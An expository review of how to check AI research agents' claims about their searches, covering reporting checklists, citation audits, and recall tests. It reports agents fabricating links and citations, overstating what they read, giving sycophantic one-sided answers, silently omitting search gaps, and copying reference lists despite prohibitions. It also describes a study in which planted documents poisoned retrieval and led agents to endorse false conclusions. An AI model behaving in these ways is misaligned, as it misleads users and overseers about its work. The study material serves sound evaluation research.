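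ARISMA, which Moghaddam and Alipour developed in consultation with 21 researchers and information specialists, gives more detail about supervision. It requires that the AI's actions be logged and reversible, and that a person sign off every consequential decision. For a search, the team first assembles a small set of studies that any good strategy must find. An AI can suggest search terms, but the team must fix the resulting query if it misses any of these studies. For screening, the team compares the AI's decisions with people's on a pilot sample before letting it influence which studies are included. Depending on the results and the stakes, the AI may then rank records, recommend exclusions for a person to check, or serve as a second reviewer.

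ARISMA also requires teams to retest a tool that has passed its pilot test if the developer updates the model, the team changes the prompt or criteria, or the mix of documents shifts substantially. A model update is easy to overlook because the company may not change the product's name. An author who reports only the name would then be citing a test of an earlier version.

Whether such rules need broad agreement before anyone uses them is a matter of dispute. Holst and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, proposed a checklist called PRISMA-trAIce. They took items from existing guidelines for reporting studies of AI, kept those that suited reviews, and arranged them to match PRISMA 2020. Authors would publish their prompts and state what share of the AI's outputs people had checked. They would also split the flow diagram, so that readers could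 see how many records the AI had excluded and how many people had. (The text puts the number of items at 14, but the table lists 17, which is the sort of slip that PRISMA's arithmetic is good at catching.)

Holst and colleagues acknowledged that they had held no formal consensus process, arguing that one could take years and produce rules for technology that was already out of date. The PRISMA Executive, which oversees PRISMA and its extensions, objected publicly in August 2026. In their letter, *PRISMA-trAIce*, Moher, Page and colleagues (2026) declined to endorse the checklist because its developers had not followed the Executive's procedures and had given very little information about how they selected the items. They said users take the PRISMA name to mean that a guideline was developed by rigorous methods, so using it for this checklist could confuse authors.

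Moher and colleagues agreed that PRISMA 2020 needs guidance on AI, which they said they were working on, and they did not object to any particular item. Their complaint, which seems reasonable, was that the developers had made an unjustified claim about their method, a problem similar to the one with survey claims. Holst and colleagues were also right that slow rules have drawbacks, but speed and consultation are partly compatible. RAISE's team released a version early and revised it in public, without using the PRISMA name.

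### Evidence on what authors disclose

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *PRISMA-LLM*, used a more empirical method to develop a checklist. They analysed 888 papers on automating systematic reviews, published up to June 2025, to see which details authors reported. Among papers since 2023, 38.0% of those that used software products reported no evaluation of how well the automation worked, compared with 9.3% of those that used language models and 13.6% of those that used older machine-learning methods.

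The pattern was stronger when papers were sorted by the complexity of their method. Among papers that relied only on off-the-shelf software, 44.4% reported no evaluation, compared with 13.4% of those that simply prompted a language model and none in the group that included agents and models with document retrieval. People who build an elaborate system often publish a paper about it, so they test it, while people who buy a product tend to use it for some other purpose. The difference is therefore not evidence that complex systems make authors more careful. An evaluation may also exist elsewhere, such as in a company's own report, though a reader would not find it in the paper.

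Researchers could also judge a system favourably and still have serious doubts about it, since a tool can save a great deal of time even if somebody has to check its work. Zabaleta and Lin classed 118 of the language-model papers as wholly positive about the system, but 52% of those papers also reported that it fell short of the reliability or performance its job required.

They based a 16-item checklist and five levels of disclosure on these patterns and on the choices they had faced while building the annotated collection of 888 papers. Each level adds details to the one before it.

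| Level | How the authors used AI | Details they add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off-the-shelf software | Product, version, role, settings and whether anyone has validated it |
| 2 | A language model with prompts only | Model, prompts, settings and number of repeated runs |
| 3 | A structured workflow | Examples, scoring rules, chains of prompts and any voting between outputs |
| 4 | Document retrieval, an adapted model or a single agent | Sources, how the system split up documents, the agent's actions and how it handled failures |
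| 5 | Several agents | Each agent's role, handoffs, stopping rules, how the system resolved conflicts, and logs that cover all the agents |

The levels describe complexity, not risk. An ordinary product that excludes studies by itself can do more damage than a team of agents that only drafts text for a person to check. So PRISMA-LLM calls for stronger testing at any level if the AI's output could change which evidence enters the review or what the review concludes. Another item requires authors to describe the documents they gave the system, including any length limits or truncation. This would reveal cases where an AI claimed to have read a paper but received only the first half.

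PRISMA-LLM is only a proposal. Most of the papers it draws on come from medicine and the life sciences, and nobody has tested the checklist with users. It carries the PRISMA name, but Zabaleta and Lin state plainly that the PRISMA Executive has not endorsed it.

The 188 reviews that Bastounis and colleagues examined suggest that reporting still falls far short of the new rules. In 92% of them, authors said they had used AI or other automation only for writing, such as proofreading or improving the language. Two reviews gave the prompts, and two others gave a generic description of what the model did. Statements about how people had checked the AI's output were largely uniform, so they may reflect a publisher's template more than what each team did.

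These figures come from May 2025, before most of the rules existed. They also cover only reviews with a dedicated AI statement, 70% of which appeared in journals that Elsevier publishes or supports. The sample therefore excludes authors who used AI without disclosing it. The 92% reflects only what authors were willing to declare, and the true share of AI use in searching and screening could be much higher.

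### When the AI makes the claim itself

All these rules are written for people who use AI and then report how they used it. When a research agent answers a question about night shifts and diabetes, there is no such author. The AI searches for studies, chooses which to include and writes the account of how it did so. Under the joint position statement, nearly everything it does would count as making or suggesting a judgment, and so would need to be declared. But the statement requires that declaration from an author who is answerable for the review, and the only person involved here is the user, who doesn't know what the AI did.

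Much of what the rules require, such as the model's version, the date and the form in which documents reached it, would be easy to carry over. The items about human oversight could also be answered honestly. If nobody checked the exclusions, the answer should include that fact, even though it would be uncomfortable for the company selling the product.

An agent cannot always supply these details itself. The model may have no information about its own version, or about the harness cutting a long page before passing it on, but it could still enter plausible answers for both on a checklist. A human author can also misremember or make things up, but the rules are at least written for someone who observed the tool from outside. For an agent's disclosure to be similarly useful, the harness would need to fill in the factual entries from its own records and leave the model to explain its choices.

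Testing in advance is another gap. ARISMA's pilot sample makes sense for a team that will spend months on one review, but a user who wants an answer in ten minutes won't label a hundred abstracts first. Only the developer can realistically test an agent across many kinds of question and publish the results, as RAISE and the joint statement already call on developers to do. Most people use commercial research agents off the shelf, trusting an evaluation that they haven't seen and that may not exist, so the finding about off-the-shelf software is discouraging.

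A journal editor can return a review that lacks a search strategy, although the audits show that journals often fail to do so. An agent's answer goes straight to the user without passing an editor. The closest substitute would be a check in the product that compares the draft with the run record and removes a claim such as "I reviewed the published literature" when the record holds only two queries and three abstracts. Unlike a peer reviewer, such a check could run on every answer.

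## Checking the citations in AI research reports

Journals can require review authors to document their searches, but someone who gets an answer from a research agent usually has only the answer and its citations, which anyone can follow. If every sentence in an answer about night shifts and diabetes has a source that supports it, the user may have little reason to care how the agent found those sources.

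There is a good case for checking only a research agent's answer. People use these agents to get answers, and a thorough search is valuable mainly because it makes a good answer more likely. A log can show that a model received the text of a study but not that the model understood it. Comparing the answer with the study reveals misreadings directly and doesn't require cooperation from the company that sells the agent. Readers already treat human authors this way, and don't ask a historian for her library records if her footnotes are accurate.

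A citation audit can test a claim like "I reviewed the published literature" only indirectly, by checking the sentences around it. The claim describes the agent's own work, so no web page can support or refute it.

### How a citation audit works

*DeepTRACE*, an audit by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, first splits an answer into statements. It sets aside irrelevant ones, such as "That's a great question!", and downloads the text of every source the answer lists. A language model then judges whether each source supports each statement.

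The results fill two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation grid *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it doesn't. In the support grid *S*, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that appear in both grids:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

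In the paper's worked example, an answer has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations lead to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. A second measure is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources support. Six of the seven statements are relevant and one of those is unsupported, which gives 1/6. Another statement cites the wrong source, but a different source on the list supports it, so the error affects only citation accuracy.

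Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. The questions included 168 on debate topics and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The table shows the results for five research agents.

| Research agent | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
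| You.com | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

The abstract of *DeepTRACE* gives citation accuracy as 40–80% across systems. (For Gemini, the paper's text gives 40.3% but its table gives 50.3%.) Citation accuracy ignores sentences without citations, so a report with one correct citation and fifty made-up claims without citations would score 100%.

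The figures for unsupported statements need more caution. For three of the seven research and search settings in the paper's full table, including GPT-5's agent, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this, so the calculation may contain a mistake. The judge was also only moderately reliable, with a correlation of 0.62 between its decisions and those of human annotators on 100 test cases.

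### Links that lead nowhere

The software used in the *DeepTRACE* audit could not open about 15% of the web addresses, and the researchers left those sources out of any calculation that needed the text. That is reasonable for pages behind a paywall, but it also leaves out citations to pages that never existed, which are the most basic failure.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked for fabricated links in the answers that ten models and research agents gave to the same 100 research questions. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive held a copy, the page had once existed and had since gone offline. If it held no copy from any date, they classed the address as fabricated.

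Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% were fabricated. The two research agents together fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and had the highest fabrication rate of any system, so the combined figure doesn't show that research agents are generally worse. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

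A fabricated address is one of the few signs in a finished report of how the agent worked, because the agent can't have read a page at an address that never existed. The archive held no copy of any of the dead links from four OpenAI search models. Rao and colleagues think this fits a model that composes addresses instead of copying them from search results, but they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it. The archive is incomplete, so a real page it never saved would count as fabricated. This error raises the rates Rao and colleagues report, although they believe those rates are too low overall.

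Fabricated links are also relatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to below 1% for all three models. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site had a paywall or blocked automated visitors. In a preliminary trial, a smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

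### Real pages and unsupported facts

A cited page can be real and on topic without containing the fact it's cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) therefore scored each citation on whether the page opened, whether it was relevant to the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's specific facts. They tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program extracted the citations, and a language model judged relevance and factual support. To calibrate the judgments of factual support, the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of them themselves.

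For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of citations passed the factual check. For most of these models, a reader who clicked on a few links and glanced at the headlines would be reassured by a report in which roughly half the citations fail.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page fetches, two of the models could make. Some of their results for the factual check were:

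| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues summarise this as an average drop of about 42%, but the figure is in percentage points. The drop was 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. They suggest that models confuse facts when combining more sources.

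Their scoring method may have contributed to the drop. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and it compares each sentence with one source at a time. A sentence that correctly combines two studies could therefore fail against both, and agents that search more probably write more such sentences. An agent with only two tool calls can't cite many pages, so the high starting figures may rest on few citations. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the drop, but the results give users a reason not to treat "I ran 150 searches" as evidence that the report is accurate.

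### Tracing an error to its origin

A score for the finished report doesn't show where its errors began. In a system with several agents, one might misread a study, another might lose the citation and a third might attach the wrong one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) finds the source of an error by comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received.

For each sentence, a language model extracts the passages in the agent's input that support it. There are then four ways for the agent to fail:

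- The passages don't fully support the sentence, which makes it a hallucination.
- They support it only with the help of material that had no citation.
- The cited passages are sufficient, but the agent's sentence has no citation.
- The sentence has citations but lacks some that it needs.

The method traces an error in the final report by first checking whether the agent that wrote the sentence was faithful to its input. If it was, the method runs the same check on the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continues back until it finds a mistake or reaches an original document.

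Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three open-source systems, using 20 research questions. In Nvidia's AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, the lead agent that assembles the report. Yet the orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of the sentences sampled from its work, compared with 70.8% for the agents that wrote research notes for it. Not everything in those notes reaches the report, so an agent can make many mistakes that never appear there.

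Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 0.9% to 14.9% of cases. AI-Q's search agent, which summarised all the documents from a query together, made mistakes in 62.0% of cases. The agents used different models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that many of the mistakes arise when agents combine sources.

The kind of error matters as well, and an audit that reports only one score doesn't distinguish between kinds. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation problems. A true sentence that has lost its citation is inconvenient, but a reader can still look for the source. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

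The diagnosis led to two simple changes to AI-Q. One was an instruction to the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and the other replaced its research notes with extracts from the sources. With each change, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so part of the gain could be due to chance. The automated labels also matched human ones on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

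This method requires a log of what each agent received. An outsider with only the report can find that a citation is wrong, but can't tell whether the agent misread the study or never received it.

### How reliable the judges are

All these audits depend on a person or a program deciding whether a source supports a sentence. *DeepTRACE* required about 80,000 such decisions, which is why researchers use language models to make them. But the models can accept citations that are clearly wrong. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, researchers changed a page number so that the citation led to the wrong page. The sentence quoted a court on the need to analyse statements in context, while the new page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 still accepted the citation. In other cases, it also made up reasons why a page supported a claim, or accepted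 a page because the topic matched.

Human specialists aren't a dependable fallback. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI research reports, which answered questions the specialists had posed about their own fields. The researchers hid some claims whose correct labels they already knew among the others. Without an AI checker, the specialists labelled 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly.

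About four in five of the hidden claims contained an error that the researchers had planted, so a participant who rejected every claim would have scored around 80%. The specialists scored lower because they missed many of the planted errors. Their 39% error rate may not apply to an ordinary report, where most claims are sound. But missing errors is the failure that matters in an audit, and these specialists had published in the field and knew that the task contained hidden tests.

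The specialists did much better when they reviewed an AI checker's verdicts and reasons. After three rounds with progressively stronger checkers, their accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. They usually kept their answers when they were right and the checker was wrong, but they never corrected a mistake that the checker shared. This suggests that the improvement came from the checker's evidence and not just from a second look, and that mistakes they both made would remain.

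Checking citations this carefully takes a lot of time or money. Huang and colleagues spent more than 400 expert hours on a dataset of 944 claims from 20 reports. Their automated checker matched the dataset's labels on 83.4% of claims with GPT-4.1, at an estimated $1.16 per claim, and on 87.2% with GPT-5. At the GPT-4.1 price, checking a report of 140 statements, about the average for GPT-5's agent in *DeepTRACE*, would cost around $160. A version that checks claims in groups of ten costs $0.21 per claim, but its accuracy is 76.3%.

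The checker in *DeepFact* searches the wider literature instead of relying on the page the report cites. Huang and colleagues chose this approach because a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so confirming that the page supports a sentence doesn't show that the sentence is true.

### What a perfect score would leave open

Suppose a flawless judge gave a report full marks because every factual sentence had a citation and every citation led to a real page that supported the sentence. The argument for checking only the output would then hold for each sentence, but not for the report's overall picture of the evidence, because the audit starts from the sources the agent chose to cite.

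A report on night shifts could accurately cite three studies that found a higher risk of diabetes but omit two that did not, because the agent either missed them or found them and left them out. In *DeepTRACE*, the agents from You.com and Perplexity cited fewer than half of the sources they listed. The unused sources may have been irrelevant, but checking only the citations would not reveal a contrary study among them.

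A report can also cite its sources accurately but select one-sided evidence. GPT-5's agent had the highest citation accuracy among the research agents in *DeepTRACE*, yet 54.7% of its answers to debate questions included no statement supporting one of the two sides. In one example, it gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, each time agreeing with the user's apparent view. Some of the questions were slanted, such as one that asked why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. But users who ask slanted questions probably need to see the opposing evidence more than other users do.

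A report's conclusion can be too strong even if the report cites studies on both sides. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. For each main conclusion, they had one AI agent search the cited documents for supporting evidence and another search them for limits and contradictions. A judge then scored the conclusion against both sets of evidence. In every combination of seven systems and four datasets, at least 22% of conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence allowed. For Gemini's research agent, the figure was 85% to 93%. An audit that checks only for one supporting passage could approve many of these conclusions, even though the contrary evidence is in documents the report cites.

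A perfect citation score wouldn't show that the agent had read its sources either. Singha Roy and colleagues found that one of the systems, GPT Luna 5.6 with web search, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. It may still have read parts of the other pages, since search results can include useful text. But a model can write a correct sentence from a search snippet and cite the whole paper. The citation would pass the check even though a claim to have read the study would be false.

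A model can also produce an answer first and then pick a source to cite. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a small open model five passages and asked it who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then copied four words from its answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the original passage was still available.

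The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers were no better overall. The test used small models and artificial edits, so these rates may not apply to commercial agents. But it shows that a model's citation can be a poor guide to which source produced the answer, even when the answer is right.

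Finally, a citation audit does not test whether the source itself is correct. If an agent accurately describes a false study, every citation can pass. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how readily agents accept such sources. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it. They varied each document's apparent format (paper, news article, blog or social media post) and the apparent authority of the institution behind it. They added these documents to the material agents could retrieve, and counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion as their own.

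No report reached the false conclusion without a planted document. When one was planted, an average of 54.7% of reports did, across two open-source agent frameworks that each ran on three models. Adding more documents or changing their position in the search results made little difference. These figures describe what happens once an agent has access to a convincing false document, not how often agents encounter one on the open web.

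The documents' appearance mattered more. In the default setting of three documents, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the documents looked like papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Timing had an even larger effect. The rate was 40.5% when the false material arrived at the start of the research and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Continuing to research after encountering the false material seems to give an agent some chance to discover the problem. Google's commercial agent also adopted the false conclusion, in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

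The models could recognise these documents as misleading. Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search check every document, and kept only the documents that all five rejected. The five included all three models that later powered the open-source agents. A model could therefore reject a document when asked to check it, then rely on the same document when writing a report to answer a question.

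Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies on one of the frameworks. They instructed the agent to verify important claims as it worked, and had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Without either remedy, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model; with both, 15% to 62% did. The second agent searched the same pool of documents as the first, so it could find the planted paper again when it looked for evidence on a false claim.

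## Testing whether a search found what exists

"I found all the relevant studies" is the hardest survey claim to check, because neither the citations nor the run record includes studies the AI never found. Checking it means estimating how much the search missed.

### Recall and precision

Researchers usually report recall together with precision, the share of the returned sources that are relevant:

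$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant sources found}}{\text{all relevant sources}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant sources found}}{\text{all sources returned}}$$

Suppose 40 cohort studies of night-shift work and diabetes exist, and an agent returns 25 papers, including 20 of those studies. Its precision is 80% (20 of 25) and its recall is 50% (20 of 40). Anyone can work out the precision by reading the 25 papers, but working out the recall requires knowing that 40 studies exist, and that number isn't in the agent's report.

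A search can usually gain recall by returning more results, but this lowers its precision. Professional reviewers accept very low precision in order to miss fewer studies. *Human‐in‐the‐Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review*, which validates a commercial review tool, puts the expected precision of searches written by experts at 1% to 5%, so reviewers look at 20 to 100 records for every study they keep. An agent that returns a short list of 15 relevant papers has favored precision over recall. Such a list may look thorough even if the search found only the obvious papers, because that search would also have high precision.

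Researchers can estimate a search's recall (the share of relevant documents it finds) by running it on a collection whose relevant documents they already know, comparing its results with those of an independent search by experts, or checking a random sample of the records it excluded.

### Collections with known answers

The cleanest way to measure whether a search found what exists is to run it on a fixed collection in which every document has a label. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) assembles ten such collections from existing datasets in fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. They range from 4,676 to 290,956 documents, and the documents to find make up 3.7% to 8.4% of each. One task is to find every biomedical paper that reports a particular drug reaction, and another is to find every statement that contradicts the passage paired with it.

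The test covered two OpenAI models in the company's Codex harness and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent completed 100 runs, ten per collection, and each run used a different random half of the documents. The agents could search the files and write programs but had no internet access. The table also includes a much simpler system, in which the cheaper model GPT-6 Luna read every document in batches of up to 20. Luna made only one pass over each collection. Costs are for one run of all ten tasks.

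| System | Recall | Precision | New tokens processed, relative to the collection | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06× | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08× | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56× | $317 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61× | $29 |

The three agents had little trouble recognising a relevant document once they had it. When Zhang and colleagues gave them only 100 documents per task, half of them relevant, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 93% to 94%. The high share of relevant documents makes precision easier to achieve, but it doesn't explain why recall was higher than in the large collections, at about 93% for all three agents. The agents would probably have recognised most of the relevant documents they missed in the large collections if they had retrieved them.

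The Codex agents' recall fell from 80.0% and 84.3% on a tenth of each collection to 48.4% and 53.1% on the full collections. Opus 5.5's recall fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%.

To find out why, the researchers checked which documents had reached the models. For each document, they listed the five-word sequences that occur in no other document in the collection, then looked for those sequences in the text that tools had returned during the run. They classed a document as "never shown" if none appeared and "mostly shown" if at least half did. They counted text that reached a subagent but not the model's own messages. The method may somewhat overestimate how much an agent read, but it is a practical way to measure coverage from a log.

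In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol had to find contradictions among 290,956 pairs of statements and passages. It printed 295 pairs and wrote a program that looked for clues such as negations, numbers and dates. It then ran the program on the whole collection and refined the rules after inspecting samples of the matches. The text of 287,809 pairs, or 98.92%, never reached the model. The run found 2,057 of the 11,638 contradictions, a recall of about 18%.

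The model had never seen 1,523 of those 2,057 correct answers either, because the program had picked them out. A check of the returned documents would have approved them all without showing how few documents the model had read or how many contradictions it had missed.

Rules like these tend to miss documents whose meaning differs from their wording. In another collection, one false claim swapped two reviewers' ratings. GPT-6 Astra's program compared the words in each claim with the words in its evidence, found both numbers, classified the claim as accurate and discarded it. By contrast, when most of a relevant document's text reached a model, the agent returned that document 91% of the time.

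Opus 5.5 usually divided the reading among subagents that ran on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, which raised recall on the full set of contradictions to 79.7%. But over Opus's 100 runs, Haiku received most of the text of 79% of the documents, compared with only about 1% for Opus itself. A claim by Opus to have read the documents would have been largely true only if it included the subagents' reading.

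Luna missed about a fifth of the relevant documents even though it was given every document, so complete coverage doesn't guarantee complete recall. But it nearly matched Opus on recall for less than a tenth of the cost, so "there were too many to read" is often a weak excuse when the set of documents is fixed.

Agents could do better or worse than these figures in literature searches. Many of the tasks depend on properties that keywords don't reveal, whereas medical papers have titles, abstracts and subject headings designed to help people find them. But the agents had every document on disk, unlike anyone searching the web. The labels also contain mistakes. An AI judge attributed 58.5% of a sample of apparent false positives to errors in the original datasets, so the agents' true precision is probably higher than the table shows.

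### What the agents disclosed

Zhang and colleagues also checked the final message of each of the 300 runs for any acknowledgement that the search might be incomplete.

| Agent | Acknowledged possible gaps | Mentioned only a limitation of the method | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the final message gave no hint that the search was incomplete. The agents could give such a warning, as they did in the other 16 runs. One message included the information a user needs, that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed". Fourteen of the 16 warnings came from runs on the largest collection. On the biomedical papers, the Codex agents received most of the text of only about 0.1% of the documents, yet none of their 20 final messages acknowledged a gap.

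The prompt asked only for a file of answers, not for an account of the search, and in a few of the runs that disclosed no gaps, the gaps were small. On the smallest collection, the Codex agents had received most of the text of more than 80% of the documents. Saying nothing about a gap is also not a false statement, but closer to what Smyth and colleagues call an omission in OverclaimBench, which compares agents' reports with their logs.

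But these messages would probably have misled a user who took the absence of a warning as a sign of completeness. The agent with the highest recall reported possible gaps most often, and the agent with the lowest recall did so least often.

### Comparisons with expert searches

Nobody has labelled the whole medical literature, so researchers usually compare an AI's results with the studies that human reviewers found. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* (Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues, 2025) is an early example. On 6 May 2025, the researchers gave ChatGPT's deep research tool a detailed prompt on AI in dental implantology, with search terms and eligibility criteria, while two reviewers searched PubMed with the same keywords.

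The reviewers found 124 records and kept 23. ChatGPT reported 114 records and 13 eligible articles, but two of the 13 did not exist. The other 11 were all among the reviewers' 23, so recall was 47.8%. Searching, selecting and validating took 19 minutes with ChatGPT and took the two reviewers 13 and 15 hours. Finding nearly half the studies in 19 minutes is useful for exploring a topic, but harmful if the user believes the tool has found them all.

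This was one run on one topic with a tool that is now old, and the comparison assumes the reviewers' own search was complete. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a radiology test, where research agents had high precision but moderate recall.

The best recent comparison, *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, covers ordinary chatbots, not research agents. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) took questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews, all published after the models' training data ended. They put each question to three chatbots with web search, posing as a patient, a clinician or a researcher, and repeated every prompt four times. On average, a single response found 39.2% of the studies in the matching review.

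| Chatbot | Mean recall | Mean number of studies listed |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.1% | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.0% | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3% | 3.9 |

Much of the difference comes from the length of the lists. The reviews included 22 studies on average, so a response that lists four can't have high recall. The prompts asked for individual studies but not for all of them, so low recall in a short answer is a failure only if the answer also claimed to be complete.

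All 720 responses together found 74.2% of the studies. Asking again, or asking a different chatbot, therefore found studies that a single answer missed, but about a quarter never appeared in any response. The odds that a chatbot would find a trial rose by 50% with each doubling of the trial's sample size, after adjusting for publication year, citations and open access. Several AI searches can therefore agree with one another and still miss the same small trials.

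An AI can also achieve high recall by copying a published review's reference list instead of doing the search it describes. The prompts prohibited the use of reviews, but 66 of Claude's 240 responses mentioned a Cochrane review, and 11 of these mentioned the review used as the answer key. The other chatbots may have used reviews without mentioning them, but Liu and colleagues had no search histories to check.

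A search can return mostly relevant articles and still miss many of the studies that exist. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) compared search tools on four cardiology topics. Three experts rated every article without knowing which tool had found it, and a median of 90% of ChatGPT-5's articles were relevant. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for the same number and type of studies as a published review on each topic, its lists overlapped with the reviews by only 42%. Of the 59 studies in the four reviews, 26 appeared in none of the results from the five tools in the main test, one of which was PubMed. Each query contributed only its top ten results, so some of the missing studies may have been further down.

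Average recall can hide complete failures. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested model-written PubMed queries against 81 published reviews. Mean recall was 62%, but 35 queries found every study in their review and 18 found none. Better prompting raised the mean to 87% and cut complete failures to three. A user still can't tell from the average whether a particular query found all the relevant studies, some of them, or none.

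The choice of denominator can also change the result. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a system that tried to recover the 29 trials in a published analysis of treatments for colorectal cancer. Its two screening agents agreed to include 12 of them and disagreed about nine, and a web search found one more. The remaining seven were not in ClinicalTrials.gov, the registry the agents searched. The system therefore found 76% of the published trials (22 of 29) and 100% of those it could have found in the registry (22 of 22). If only agreed inclusions count, it found 41% of the published trials (12 of 29). All three figures are legitimate, but only the 76% describes how much of the published evidence the search reached.

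Human searches also miss studies. *BibliZap* tested a tool that follows citations from one paper to another. Screening all the PubMed results found 75% of the studies already known to be relevant, and screening another 3,000 articles from the citation tool raised this to 90%. Recall measured against a single expert search is therefore only relative. An AI gets no credit for finding a good study the experts missed, and studies that both missed aren't counted.

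### Sampling what a search set aside

If a search returns many records and the system rejects most of them, a checker can test the rejects directly. Suppose an agent retrieves 10,050 records on night-shift work and diabetes, keeps 50 as relevant and rejects 10,000. The checker draws 300 of the rejects at random, reads them carefully and finds nothing relevant.

The best single guess is that the agent missed nothing, but the sample can't rule out a fair number of misses. If a share *p* of the rejects were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

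$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01$$

Up to about 1% of the rejects, or 100 records, could therefore be relevant. With 50 found and 100 missed, recall would be 50/150, or one third. The same clean sample would be far more reassuring if the agent had kept 2,000 relevant records, because recall would then be 2,000/2,100, or 95%.

The statement "We checked 300 of the rejected records and found nothing" means very little unless the reader knows how many records the agent kept and how many it rejected. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) makes this point about human screening, where reviewers often treat a low share of relevant records among the unread ones as proof that they can stop.

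Their test works backwards from a target. If a team found *r* relevant records before sampling and *k* in the sample, and wants a recall of at least τ, the smallest number of relevant records among the rejects that would mean failure is:

$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{r+k}{\tau} - r + 1 \right\rfloor$$

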